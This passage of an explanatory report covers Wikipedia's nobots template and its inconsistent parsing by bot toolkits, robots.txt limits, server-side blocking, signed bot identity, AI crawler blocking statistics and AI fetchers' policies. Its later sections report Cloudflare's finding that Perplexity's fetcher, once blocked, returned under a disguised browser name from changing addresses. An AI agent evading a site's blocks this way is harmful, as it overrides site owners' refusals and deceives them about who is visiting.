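| Tag on the page | HagermanBot | AzaBot | OldBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{{nobots}}` | Stays off | Stays off | Edits |
| `{{bots}}` with `allow=HagermanBot` | Edits | Stays off | Edits |
| `{{bots}}` with `deny=HagermanBot` | Stays off | Edits | Edits |
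| `{{bots}}` with `deny=none` | Edits | Edits | Edits |

### Thirty lines of code

The check in mwbot is short enough to follow from start to finish. Mehta wrote it in 30 lines of the programming language Rust. In plain words, they amount to this:

```
For each bots or nobots tag on the page:
    For each setting in the tag:
        allow:  if the value is "none", don't edit
                if the list has "all" or my name, edit
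        deny:   if the value is "none", edit
                if the list has "all" or my name, don't edit
    If the tag is nobots and has no settings, don't edit
If nothing above gave an answer, edit
```

If a bot is called Username and the page carries `{{bots|deny=Example,Username}}`, the function finds the tag, reads the `deny` setting and splits its value at the comma. The second name matches the bot's, so the bot doesn't edit. Mehta published the function with nine examples as automatic tests, including this one. The bot may edit in four of the nine.

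The tests leave out one common case. If the page carries `{{bots|allow=Example}}`, Username should stay off because it isn't on the list. But the function doesn't find "none", "all" or the bot's name, so it reaches the last line and lets the bot edit. An editor therefore can't use the template to admit one bot and keep out others built on this version of mwbot. The function also compares names exactly, without trimming spaces, so in `deny=Example, Username` the second name begins with a space and doesn't match.

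These are honest mistakes by a programmer who was trying to support the tag. They resemble the errors in the robots.txt parser that Longpre's team wrote.

### One tag, several readings

Wikipedia's documentation includes a warning about a tag that looks right and isn't:

```
{{bots|deny=Bot1|deny=Bot2}}
```

The editor who writes this wants to keep out both bots, but should have put both names in one list, as in `deny=Bot1,Bot2`. According to the documentation, the mistaken tag may exclude both bots, one of them or neither. The result varies because each programmer searched for names differently, and the sample code on the same page alone produces all three results. The table shows which bots stay off under six of those samples and under Pywikibot, a widely used toolkit for writing bots in Python.

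| Code | `deny=Bot1,Bot2` (correct) | Two `deny` settings (mistaken) | `allow=Bot1` (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended result | Both | No defined result | Bot2 |
| PHP sample | Both | Both | Bot2 |
| Java sample | Both | Both | Neither |
| Perl sample | Both | Neither | Bot2 |
| JavaScript sample | Both | Neither | Bot2 |
| C# and VB.NET samples | Bot2 | Bot2 | Neither |
| Pywikibot | Both | One of the two | Bot2 |

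The PHP sample looks for the bot's name anywhere between the first `deny=` and the closing brackets, so it finds either Bot1 or Bot2. The Perl sample splits the same text at commas, but there are none, so it gets a single name, "Bot1|deny=Bot2", which belongs to no bot.

The C# and VB.NET samples look for a bot's name directly before the closing brackets. Only Bot2 is in that position, so Bot1 keeps editing. Pywikibot splits the tag into settings but uses only one, which also leaves one bot free to edit. The C# and VB.NET samples mishandle the correct tag too, excluding only the last bot in a list of several.

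A `{{bots}}` tag with no names is supposed to allow every bot, but the Python sample treats it as a ban.

Editors can't easily notice any of this because the tag displays nothing whether or not it is correct. They discover a mistake only when the wrong bot edits the page.

Bots can also obey a nobots tag that wasn't meant as an instruction. In *Nobots detection prohibits editing even if nobots is commented out*, UserB (2015) reported that the DotNetWikiBot toolkit had refused to edit a page that only quoted the tag as an example, between markers that disable templates. The developers closed the report without a fix. For the page's writer, this error is less harmful than ignoring a real tag, because the bot only skips some work.

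Wikis also disagree about the syntax. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Bug*, a thread on the site where Wikipedia's software developers track faults, began with a complaint that Pywikibot misread `{{nobots|allow=Foo}}`. One developer replied that this had never been a valid tag, because only `{{bots}}` takes `allow`. Geiger's account of the early days includes a tag of this form, so people may well have used it before the rules settled. Another participant said that Czech Wikipedians saw no point in having two templates for one job and wanted to keep only nobots, with all the settings attached to it. The German Wikipedia had its own form, in which the bot's name directly follows `nobots`.

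The developers decided that Pywikibot should follow each wiki's documentation and leave any change to the wikis' communities, but they still rewrote the check. Pywikibot now does not edit a page if it finds a named setting inside a nobots tag, so HagermanBot, if it ran on Pywikibot today, would stay off a page marked `{{nobots|allow=HagermanBot}}`. In another thread, *Allow configuration of the "nobots" template name*, Wesalius asked to be able to choose which template Pywikibot looks for. A developer explained that this was hard to offer because "every wiki seems to implement their own style".

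### How toolkits spread the check

Most operators don't have to write this code because the toolkits people use to make bots include the check and turn it on by default. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, publishes the code for one such toolkit, Pywikibot. Its save function looks for the tag every time unless the operator has turned the check off, so someone can write a bot that complies with the nobots template without ever having heard of it.

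People who don't program can use the check through AutoWikiBrowser. Wikipedia describes it as an editing program that loads pages from a list, makes the changes the user has set up and shows each result for the user to save or skip. It can also run as a bot. AutoWikiBrowser has supported both tags since version 3.2, and an editor can write `deny=AWB` to refuse every bot based on it without knowing the bots' names.

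Operators can turn the check off in each of these tools:

| Tool | How the operator switches the check off |
|---|---|
| Pywikibot | Set `ignore_bot_templates=True` in the settings file, or add `force=True` when saving one page |
| AutoWikiBrowser | Choose "Ignore {{bots}} and {{nobots}}" in the preferences |
| mwbot | Turn off the `respect_nobots` setting |

Wikipedia's *AutoWikiBrowser/使用手冊*, the Chinese manual, lists the AutoWikiBrowser option among ordinary choices such as which language edition to work on. There are good reasons to offer such a switch. Pywikibot skips the check when it "touches" a page, which means saving it unchanged so that the server refreshes its records. A bot that delivers compulsory notices may also have to ignore a tag.

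Programmers once had to write code to make their bots obey the tag. Pywikibot now obeys it unless the operator changes a setting, so a careless operator's bot usually complies. But a mistake in a toolkit affects the bots built on it. Every bot built on mwbot 0.7.1 with the check switched on, for example, has the same gap in its handling of `allow`.

### When the tag does harm

A nobots tag on a person's own talk page mostly affects that person, but a tag on an article affects everyone who reads or edits it, because it keeps out useful bots along with the one that caused the trouble. Wikipedia relies on these useful bots. Geiger reports that in January 2011 a single bot, ClueBot NG, made 13.7% of all the edits that undid someone else's change. When its volunteer-run servers failed for days at a time that spring, editors took almost twice as long to remove bad edits.

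The documentation therefore advises against using the tag on articles "as a blunt instrument". If a bot keeps making the same mistake, the editor should raise it with the bot's owner or other bot developers, and remove the tag once the problem is fixed. Another wiki's *Template:Bots* page recommends the tag mainly for user pages and user talk pages. This advice is sound, because a tag on one article doesn't stop the bot from making the same mistake on thousands of others, and the owner may never hear of the problem. An editor who needs a tag in the meantime can use `deny` with that bot's name, which doesn't block other bots.

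Editors who refuse bot messages on their own talk pages can miss notices that a picture they uploaded has no source or licence, or that someone has proposed deleting an article they wrote. They can also refuse only certain types of message. For example, `optout=afd` stops notices of deletion debates about articles, and `optout=nosource,nolicense` stops notices about pictures without a source or licence. The debates and deletions go ahead regardless. Under the documentation, editors who tag their own talk page accept that their work may be deleted without notice, and tagging someone else's talk page counts as vandalism.

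Editors may not opt out of vandalism warnings or notices of copyright violations. But a plain `{{nobots}}` tag keeps away every bot that obeys it, including bots that deliver these messages. With the PHP sample, even `optout=all` makes a bot skip the page completely. Whoever writes a bot that delivers copyright notices therefore has to add an exception or switch the check off.

Opting out by message type is also the least reliable part of the system. It was added in April 2008, more than a year after the original tag, and support varies from bot to bot, according to Nictiz's copy of the documentation. The Perl sample compares the message type with the tag only if the bot's author supplies the type. mwbot's check ignores `optout`. Pywikibot's check treats it as an invalid setting, logs a warning for the operator and lets the bot post its message.

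## Why a rule cannot stop a bot that ignores it

When an operator switches off Pywikibot's check, the bot edits tagged pages and Wikipedia saves the edits. A crawler that never downloads robots.txt can likewise fetch disallowed pages, because only the crawler's own code applies the rules. RFC 9309 doesn't require servers to check requests against the file, and it states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". The server answers any valid request unless a separate mechanism refuses it. Because clients choose their own names, that mechanism needs another way to identify them.

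### Three bots and one file

Suppose a company posts this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Disallow: /staff-salaries/
```

A bot that never asks for robots.txt can request /drafts/plan.html straight away. The server doesn't check whether the same client fetched robots.txt first. Bots like this are easy to find. Liu and colleagues told apps in ChatGPT's app store to open pages on test sites, one of which refused all crawlers. The requests came from 23 crawlers run by outside companies, and 20 of those crawlers never fetched robots.txt. (People disagree about whether the file even applies to a program that fetches a page because someone has just asked for it.)

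A bot may also try to read the file and fail, as one of the 23 crawlers did because of a bug that made it fetch robots.txt incorrectly. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file from the researchers' sites and took disallowed pages anyway. A crawler that misreads a rule can leave the same entries in the server's log as one that defies it, with a request for robots.txt followed by requests for disallowed pages. The site's owner can't tell from the log whether emailing the operator would solve the problem.

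Someone may also read the file to find out what the company would rather keep quiet. The company can't keep the file private, because crawlers have to read it. Without the last line, a stranger would need a link or a lucky guess to learn that /staff-salaries/ exists. Including the line is therefore worse than leaving it out in this case, because it reveals the folder without blocking access to it.

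Koster and colleagues warn that "Listing paths in the robots.txt file exposes them publicly". They advise owners who need to control access to use a real security measure, such as HTTP Authentication, in which the server withholds a page from anyone who can't supply credentials such as a username and password. Someone who finds the page's address in robots.txt still can't open it without them. If the page isn't secret and the owner only wants to keep it out of search results, a noindex header is safer than a Disallow line, because the server sends the header only to clients that already have the page's address.

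### The same test on a wiki

An edit is also a request to the server, which checks whether the account may edit the page but does not enforce the nobots tag. OldBot, the imaginary bot that never looks for the tag, can therefore save changes to a tagged page, and so can a bot that misreads the tag.

The nobots tag can also help someone with bad intentions, though less than robots.txt can, because the tagged pages are already public. Wiki software keeps a public list of the pages that use each template, so a vandal could find pages that compliant cleanup bots skip.

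Ignoring a nobots tag usually does less lasting harm than ignoring robots.txt. The wiki keeps every earlier version of a page, so any editor can undo a bot's change, whereas a site owner can't take back a page that a crawler has downloaded. It is also easier to tell who is responsible on the wiki. HagermanBot had to log in, and no one without its password could edit under its name, while any crawler can call itself Googlebot.

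### Could a server enforce its own robots.txt?

A programmer could make the server enforce robots.txt. Before sending a page, the server would look up the client's user agent in the file, find the longest matching rule and return a 403 error if that rule was a Disallow. The matching procedure in RFC 9309 would work as well on a server as in a crawler.

Cloudflare sells a feature called Bot Preference Sync, which Lee introduced in *Say it once* in August 2026. A site owner chooses a policy for search crawlers, training crawlers and AI agents, and Cloudflare uses it both to write robots.txt and to decide which bots to block. Lee argues that the file and the blocking should match because some crawlers treat a mismatch as an excuse to disregard the file or try to get around the block.

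A server can enforce the rules in robots.txt, but it would do so through access control, using the file as its settings. The 403 error would stop the bot even if the owner never published the file.

The server would also have to work out which rules apply to each visitor, which is much harder for it than for a crawler's programmers. GPTBot's programmers know that they are writing GPTBot, but the server has only the name that the client sent. Applying the `User-agent: *` group is harder still, because the server would have to tell crawlers from browsers. If it applied a `Disallow: /` in that group to every client, it would shut out all human readers.

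In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) tested how sites respond to the name a client gives, known as its user agent. They requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites under different names, keeping the software and network address the same. When they used the name ChatGPT-User, which belongs to the program that fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, 74% of sites returned the same page they gave a Chrome browser, 5% returned an altered page and 21% refused. Refusal rates for the AI names they tried ranged from 18% to 28%, compared with 5.7% for an unknown bot name and 0.5% for Firefox's name.

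Most of the refusals disappeared when the same program identified itself as a browser. The blocks therefore fall mainly on operators who name their bots truthfully.

They also had Anthropic's real page fetcher request some of the pages. It sent the same name as their imitation, but from one of Anthropic's published network addresses, and it received 77% of the pages that the imitation had been denied. Many of these sites apparently accept Claude and block only clients that claim to be Claude but can't prove it.

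### Mechanisms that do refuse

Every form of access control needs some information about the client, and each one stops some visitors by mistake. On the open web, the main options are these:

| Mechanism | What the server needs to know | Whom it wrongly stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent block | The bot's name, as the bot gives it | Bots the owner would accept if they could prove their identity | A line of configuration for each name, and regular updates |
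| Address block | The network addresses the bot uses | People and programs that share those addresses | Updates whenever the addresses change |
| Challenge, such as a CAPTCHA | Whether the visitor acts like a person with an ordinary browser | People with disabilities or unusual browsers, and useful bots | Visitors' time, and often a fee to a security company |
| Proof of work | Whether the client has completed a calculation | Visitors whose browsers don't run scripts, and simple useful bots | Processor time and battery power for every visitor |
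| Signed identity | The operator's public key, and which operators to admit | Honest bots without signatures, if the site demands them | A small calculation for each request, and key management for the operator |

Blocking by address works best when the operator publishes the addresses its bot uses. Operators did this for nine of the 21 AI crawlers that Liu and colleagues listed. A server that has the addresses can refuse the crawler whatever name it gives, and can detect spoofing, in which a program presents another program's user agent as its own. But an operator can also send requests from other addresses. Chowdhury recounts that in 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using other addresses and undeclared names to crawl sites that had disallowed its crawler.

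Hosts sometimes block or challenge bots without asking their customers. Liu and colleagues found that ArtStation and Carbonmade put CAPTCHA-like challenges in front of all automated requests, and that Weebly refused clients that identified as ClaudeBot or Bytespider. ArtStation's users can't write a rule in robots.txt, but the challenges still give them some protection. However, they can't adjust the challenges to let in a crawler they like.

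Proof of work requires every visitor's computer to do a calculation before it gets a page, so the server doesn't have to identify visitors. A person who opens one page may wait a second. At a second per page, a crawler would need more than 11 days of processor time to fetch a million pages. That could deter a hobbyist, but an operator with 100 processors would finish in about three hours. Welcome crawlers have to do the calculation too. If the owner wants to exempt Googlebot, the server still has to identify it.

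### Signed bot identity

Web Bot Auth is an attempt to solve that problem. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a fixed address on its website. The bot signs each request with the secret key. The server downloads and saves the public key, then uses it to check the signatures. A program that copies only the bot's user agent can't produce a valid signature, because it doesn't have the secret key.

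The system is still a draft. According to Chowdhury, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force adopted it on 1 September 2026 and intends to make it a standard.

Chowdhury also found that checking a signature raised a test server's typical response time from 0.05 to 0.26 milliseconds, a difference no visitor would notice. The server shared one processor core with the program generating the requests, and the check reduced its capacity from about 15,900 requests per second to 3,000. Most sites receive far fewer than that, and more cores would raise the limit.

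A signature is most useful for admitting a bot. If a site's owner wants to let in Googlebot, a valid signature from Google confirms that the request is from Google. A signature is less useful for keeping a bot out, because the bot's operator can leave it off, and the request then looks like one from any other unsigned client. The site can't refuse all unsigned requests without losing its readers, because their browsers don't sign requests this way either. Chowdhury acknowledges that the system "cannot force a client to sign". It can give operators a reason to sign, such as access to pages that the site withholds from unsigned clients.

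Under Chowdhury's proposal, bots also sign a statement of purpose, such as fetching a page for search. The signature proves who made the statement, but not that it is true.

Admitting only identified bots to websites could disadvantage small operators. In *Your site, your rules*, the July 2026 announcement of Cloudflare's new bot controls, Lee and Becker concede that their own system for passing trust between companies may not extend beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable". A student with good intentions could still lack the standing to get a research crawler admitted.

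### Refusing an edit

Wikis have their own forms of access control. The server applies all of these before it saves an edit:

| Mechanism | What the server needs to know | Whom it wrongly stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page protection | The account's age, record and rights | New and unregistered editors | The edits those people would have made |
| Edit filter | A pattern that identifies unwanted edits | People whose good edits match the pattern | Volunteers' time to write and test it, and a check on every edit |
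| Account block | Which account is responsible | The bot's useful tasks, if the block covers the whole wiki | An administrator's time and the lost work |

Page protection is a poor tool against bots because it restricts editing by account standing, and an approved bot usually has more standing than a newcomer. If an administrator protects a page strictly enough to stop the bot, most people can't edit it either.

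A block is more precise. A Wikipedia administrator can block an account from the whole wiki or only from particular pages. A block on one page is the enforceable counterpart of `{{bots|deny=HagermanBot}}`. The bot can't save changes to that page, whatever its code does, but it can still edit other pages.

An edit filter could enforce the nobots tag by rejecting an edit if the page contains the tag and the account has the "bot" mark that the wiki gives to approved bots. The filter would stop OldBot if OldBot had the mark, but it would miss a bot running on an ordinary account. The server can check which account is editing, but not whether a person or a program is using it. Without exceptions, the filter would also stop bots from delivering copyright violation notices, which editors may not refuse.

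### How many sites block AI crawlers

Liu and colleagues tested the 10,000 most popular sites as of October 2024. They loaded each site in an automated browser with Chrome's usual user agent, then again under two Anthropic names, ClaudeBot and anthropic-ai. They chose Anthropic because it didn't publish its crawlers' addresses at the time, so a site that wanted to refuse them would probably identify them by name. They counted a site as blocking if it sent the page to the Chrome user agent but an error or a block page to the Anthropic ones.

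| Sites | Date | What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 most popular sites | October 2024 | Blocks the two Anthropic names | 14% | Liu and colleagues |
| Cloudflare customers among them | October 2024 | Uses Cloudflare's AI block | 5.7% | Liu and colleagues |
| Reputable news sites | 2025 | Blocks ClaudeBot | 24.8% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| Reputable news sites | 2025 | Blocks anthropic-ai | 18.0% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
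| Misinformation sites | 2025 | Blocks ClaudeBot | 25.6% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| Misinformation sites | 2025 | Blocks anthropic-ai | 10.2% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| 10,000 most popular sites | 2026 | Refuses a given AI name | 18–28% | Chen and colleagues |

Active blocking of AI crawlers probably grew between 2024 and 2026, but by less than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues couldn't test 1,487 sites because those sites refused their browser under any name. Excluding these sites raises their 14% to about 17%. Chen and colleagues leave such sites out. They also tried up to three pages per site and counted a site as blocking if any of those pages was blocked, which raises their figures.

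Few of the sites that block AI crawlers also restrict them in robots.txt. Of the 1,433 sites that blocked the Anthropic names in 2024, only 35 explicitly restricted them in robots.txt. In the 2026 study, 88% of the refusals of AI page fetchers had no matching rule in robots.txt. Surveys of robots.txt files therefore miss most of the sites that block AI programs.

Judging by their robots.txt files, misinformation sites look far more open to AI than reputable news sites, but both groups blocked ClaudeBot at about the same rate. Only one of the 56 misinformation sites that blocked both Anthropic user-agent names also disallowed both in robots.txt. Many of these sites' owners may never have decided anything about AI. Chen and colleagues attribute the refusals they found to a few intermediaries, and a hosting or security company can block a crawler for thousands of customers at once.

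Cloudflare is the most important of these companies. When its "Block AI Bots" setting was new, Liu and colleagues looked for it on the 2,018 popular sites that used Cloudflare. They could determine the setting for 1,875 sites, 107 of which had turned it on. About a quarter of those 107 also disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt, twice the rate among the other Cloudflare sites.

Cloudflare didn't say which bots the switch covered, so the researchers sent requests to their own site under about 600 names. The switch blocked 17 AI user agents but let through Applebot and OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot. A customer who took the switch's label literally would have expected it to block both.

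Cloudflare has changed its policy several times since. It began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). A year later, Lee and Becker announced that, for sites joining from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare would by default block training crawlers and AI agents on pages with advertising and allow search crawlers. Lee replaced that plan in August. New customers who say they earn money from advertising now start with a setting that disallows training, and everyone else starts with no blocks.

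*Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 17% of all Cloudflare sites were blocking AI training by September. Under 1% refused search crawlers. The 17% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 5.7%, which covered only very popular sites.

### When one crawler does two jobs

Even if a server could identify every bot perfectly, it couldn't block only AI training. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler to collect pages for both search and AI. Googlebot's request for an article is the same whether Google will later use the article for search, training or both. If the server blocks Googlebot to prevent training, the site loses its place in search as well.

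Few site owners can do without the visitors Google sends them, which Chowdhury puts at roughly 88% of all referral visitors. *Google's AI advantage* (Palmieri and Hufnagel, January 2026) reports that, among customers using Cloudflare's tool for controlling AI crawlers, nearly seven times as many sites blocked other popular AI crawlers, such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot, as blocked Googlebot and Bingbot. This leaves a large gap in what blocking can do, because crawlers that mix purposes in this way made more than 36% of the crawler requests that Cloudflare classified in June 2026.

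The owner's remaining option is to let the crawler in and ask the company not to train on the page. Google and Apple provide names for this, such as Google-Extended, which owners can disallow in robots.txt. The crawler still downloads the page, and the owner depends on the company to honour the request. The owner cannot check this in server logs, because any training happens on the company's own machines.

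Lee and Becker's July plan for Cloudflare would have applied the strictest relevant setting to each crawler, so any customer who blocked training would also have blocked Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot from 15 September. On that date Cloudflare introduced a compromise instead. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the compromise as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, and calls their crawlers "Accountable".

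Under the new "Disallow AI Training" setting, Cloudflare blocks crawlers that only collect training data, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. It lets in the three companies' mixed-use crawlers but adds a request in robots.txt that they not use the site for training. Rijo points out that this request protects the site only if the companies comply. Microsoft doesn't expect to support it until early 2027. Site owners can instead choose "Block", which now stops all three crawlers but also removes the site from the companies' search engines.

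Cloudflare does have more leverage than an owner with a text file. Lee lists what the operator of a mixed-use crawler must do to avoid a block on sites that disallow training:

- obey a "no training" preference in robots.txt
- let site owners opt out of AI summaries
- show owners which of their pages were available for training
- show publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's search results

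A company that breaks these terms could lose access to many sites at once. But Cloudflare would first have to find out, and neither it nor the site owner can observe training.

Site owners also risk losing search traffic by accident. In August, *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites* (Montti, 2026) relayed an anecdotal complaint that a block on training bots had kept Google from indexing sites. Cloudflare says its training blocks didn't yet apply to mixed-use crawlers then, so if the complaint was accurate, something had gone wrong.

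Palmieri and Hufnagel want regulators to make Google split Googlebot into a separate crawler for each purpose. A site could then admit the search crawler and block the one that collects training data, without having to trust Google's handling of the page afterwards. Cloudflare would gain because it sells crawler blocking, but the technical argument is sound, and Google already runs nearly 20 other crawlers.

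Palmieri and Hufnagel report that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) called separation an "equally effective intervention" but declined to require it after Google argued that it would be too onerous. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, obliges Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI. *The tiger awakes*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the final rule does not require separation. British publishers still have to let Googlebot in and rely on Google to carry out their choice, but Google is now legally required to offer them that choice.

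## Which programs the rules apply to

Site owners address robots.txt to crawlers, so an operator can decline to follow it by arguing that its program isn't a crawler. Koster and colleagues leave room for this argument. They define crawlers only as "automated clients", and their one example is search engines' indexing crawlers. They justify the rules by saying that owners may find it inconvenient if crawlers visit every address on a site.

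Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether a museum opens on Mondays. ChatGPT chooses the museum's page of opening hours, one of OpenAI's programs downloads it, and ChatGPT answers from the text. No person typed the address or clicked a link, so the program fits the definition. But it fetched one page, followed no links and ran only because someone asked a question, so it has little in common with a search engine's crawler.

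Google calls this kind of program a user-triggered fetcher. According to its documentation, crawlers discover and scan websites automatically, whereas a fetcher typically makes a single request for a user. Google's list of fetchers includes programs that read pages aloud, preview links in chat messages and download the sources that someone adds to a project in NotebookLM, Google's research assistant. It also includes Feedfetcher, which Google itself describes as "crawling" news feeds, and Google-Agent, which AI agents use to move around the web and perform actions. Google's description of a fetcher fits a link preview well, but not Feedfetcher or Google-Agent.

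### Browser or crawler?

Perplexity has argued most openly that robots.txt doesn't cover fetchers. Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. Robots.txt is for programs that explore websites on their own.
2. A user-triggered fetcher requests a page only when a person wants something from it.
3. That person could open the page in a browser, and nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt.
4. People should be able to read the same pages whether they use a browser or an assistant.

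The opposing argument starts from the site owner:

1. Owners publish pages for visitors, who see advertising, subscribe or buy something.
2. When an assistant reads the page and answers the question, the person usually never arrives.
3. Assistants do this for millions of people.
4. A program that takes content on that scale and sends few visitors back is what the owner meant to refuse.

The second step of Perplexity's argument depends on what the person asked for. Someone who gives NotebookLM a web address has chosen the page, but when someone asks ChatGPT about opening hours, the software chooses the pages.

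Perplexity also said that its agents use what they fetch "immediately to answer the user's question", according to Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet*. Other companies' assistants sometimes keep pages and reuse them. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, set up two websites, hid unguessable codes in the pages and asked AI search services to report the codes. Sometimes a service gave the right code for a page without sending a new request, so it must have kept a copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all used a page fetched for one account to answer a question from another, whereas a browser that stores pages doesn't share them with other users. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for half an hour to more than a day.

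Chen, Canini and colleagues think fetchers arguably fall under robots.txt because they pass the page to software, while a browser shows it to a person. That difference isn't enough on its own, because a program that reads pages aloud for a blind person also passes them to software. Whether the person gets the page itself or an answer that replaces it matters more.

The site owner's argument has weak points too. The best evidence that people don't click through to sources comes from the Pew Research Center, which recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Chowdhury reports that they clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary in only 1% of the visits where a summary appeared. But Google can write those summaries from pages that Googlebot collected earlier, so the finding is only indirect evidence about fetchers.

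A program that fetches pages at people's request doesn't become a crawler just because it makes many requests. Chen, Canini and colleagues cite Cloudflare figures showing that the number of pages AI assistants requested to answer people's questions rose more than 15-fold in 2025. But a popular page also gets millions of visits from browsers, and its owner welcomes them. The owner objects to the assistants' requests because they bring nothing in return, which can also be true of visits from a person with an ad blocker.

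What the owner meant to refuse depends on the rule. An owner who wrote `Disallow: /` under `User-agent: *` in 2010 can't have had AI assistants in mind. But the same line under `User-agent: ChatGPT-User` plainly refuses that fetcher, whether or not it counts as a crawler. To justify ignoring such a rule, an operator has to argue that owners shouldn't choose which software their readers use. That is a much bolder claim, since owners already make this choice whenever they block a program at the server.

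Few companies that want to be found block fetchers such as ChatGPT-User. Mehri and colleagues found that 93 startups named ChatGPT-User in their robots.txt files, but only one blocked it by name. Just 5 of the 569 sites in the study blocked any fetcher of this kind.

### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

Perplexity defended itself in August 2025 against an accusation from Cloudflare. Some Cloudflare customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and set their firewalls to block both of its declared names, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. They complained that Perplexity could still read their sites.

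Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's investigation in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, posted robots.txt files refusing all bots, and blocked Perplexity's declared crawler names at the firewall. When Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the domains, Perplexity gave details of their content.

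According to Corral and colleagues, requests came under Perplexity's declared name until the firewall refused them, and others then arrived under the user agent of Chrome on a Mac. These came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range, and the addresses changed in response to blocks. Cloudflare estimated this disguised traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million a day under the name Perplexity-User. When Cloudflare successfully blocked the disguised client too, Perplexity's answers became less specific. Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list of verified bots and added the disguised client to the traffic its customers can block.

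Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had counted someone else's traffic. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes the company as saying that the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, which rents out cloud-based browsers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only for specialised tasks, making fewer than 45,000 requests a day. Daring Fireball (2025) quotes another explanation from Perplexity, that Cloudflare "needed a clever publicity moment" and had picked a well-known customer.

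Perplexity could be right about the total. Cloudflare recognised the disguised client by combining machine learning with network signals, and outsiders can't easily check how well that worked. Cloudflare also sells the blocking tools that its post recommends. But a mistake in the total wouldn't explain the requests to the test domains, which almost nobody knew about until Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about them. If BrowserBase made those requests, it presumably made them for Perplexity.

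The companies were also arguing about different things. Fast Company Middle East observes that Perplexity didn't deny bypassing robots.txt. Perplexity defended the practice by arguing that a site that would show a page to a person should also show it to a bot acting for that person. Corral and colleagues call Perplexity-User a crawler, although every request in their test followed a question that someone had typed. They therefore assume the point that Perplexity disputes.

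However, Perplexity's argument covers only robots.txt. A firewall rule that blocks Perplexity-User is access control, and it applies whether or not Perplexity-User counts as a crawler. Even if a fetcher may ignore robots.txt, its operator isn't entitled to give it a false name after the server has blocked it.

### What the operators promise

Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt, which disallowed it, and stopped, and no disguised client followed. Corral and colleagues cited OpenAI as an example of good practice. Liu and colleagues likewise listed ChatGPT-User as obeying robots.txt, according to both OpenAI's documentation and their own tests.

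Four months later OpenAI changed its policy. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* compares the documentation before and after 9 December 2025. The old introduction offered site owners robots.txt tags for all three of OpenAI's programs, while the new one mentions only GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. OpenAI now writes that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to the third, ChatGPT-User, because a user initiates its actions.

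"May not" leaves unclear whether the fetcher ever checks the file. Chen, Canini and colleagues saw no request for robots.txt from ChatGPT-User in tests between September and November 2026. The test sites' files allowed everything, so the tests could show which fetchers requested the file but not whether they would obey its rules.

Anthropic, by contrast, still tells site owners that all its bots honour robots.txt, including Claude-User, which fetches pages when people ask Claude questions. It discourages owners from blocking its IP addresses instead, because its bots then can't read the file. The page that gives this advice refers readers elsewhere for information about Claude-Agent, the name for browsers that Anthropic hosts so that Claude can complete tasks for people.

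Perplexity currently says that Perplexity-User generally ignores robots.txt because a person asked for the page, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. Meta's documentation already made an exception for its fetcher when Liu and colleagues read it.

| Operator | Fetcher | Stated policy on robots.txt | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
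| Anthropic | Claude-User | Honours it | October 2026 | Anthropic |
| Google | Google-Agent, NotebookLM and others | Generally ignores it | Current page, undated | Google |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalFetcher | Does not promise to respect it | 2025 | Liu and colleagues |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply" | Since December 2025 | OpenAI |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally ignores it | 2026 | Search Engine Journal |
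| xAI | No declared name | No statement | November 2026 | Chen, Canini and colleagues |

These differences make it hard to write a file that does what its owner wants. Consider a publisher who wants to appear in ChatGPT's search results but doesn't want AI companies to train on its articles or fetch them to answer questions:

```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
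User-agent: Claude-User
Disallow: /
```

If the companies act as they say, OAI-SearchBot will visit, and GPTBot and Claude-User will stay away. ChatGPT-User may fetch the articles anyway. According to OpenAI's documentation, disallowing OAI-SearchBot too would remove the publisher from ChatGPT's search answers but wouldn't keep ChatGPT-User out.

Owners don't seem to base their rules on which companies comply. Search Engine Journal reports figures for the first half of 2026 from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots. More sites disallowed ChatGPT-User than any other fetcher. Claude-User is the one whose operator promises to obey, but 26% of North American sites and only 9% of European sites disallowed it. ChatGPT-User is better known, and many owners may have added a rule for it while OpenAI still said it would comply.

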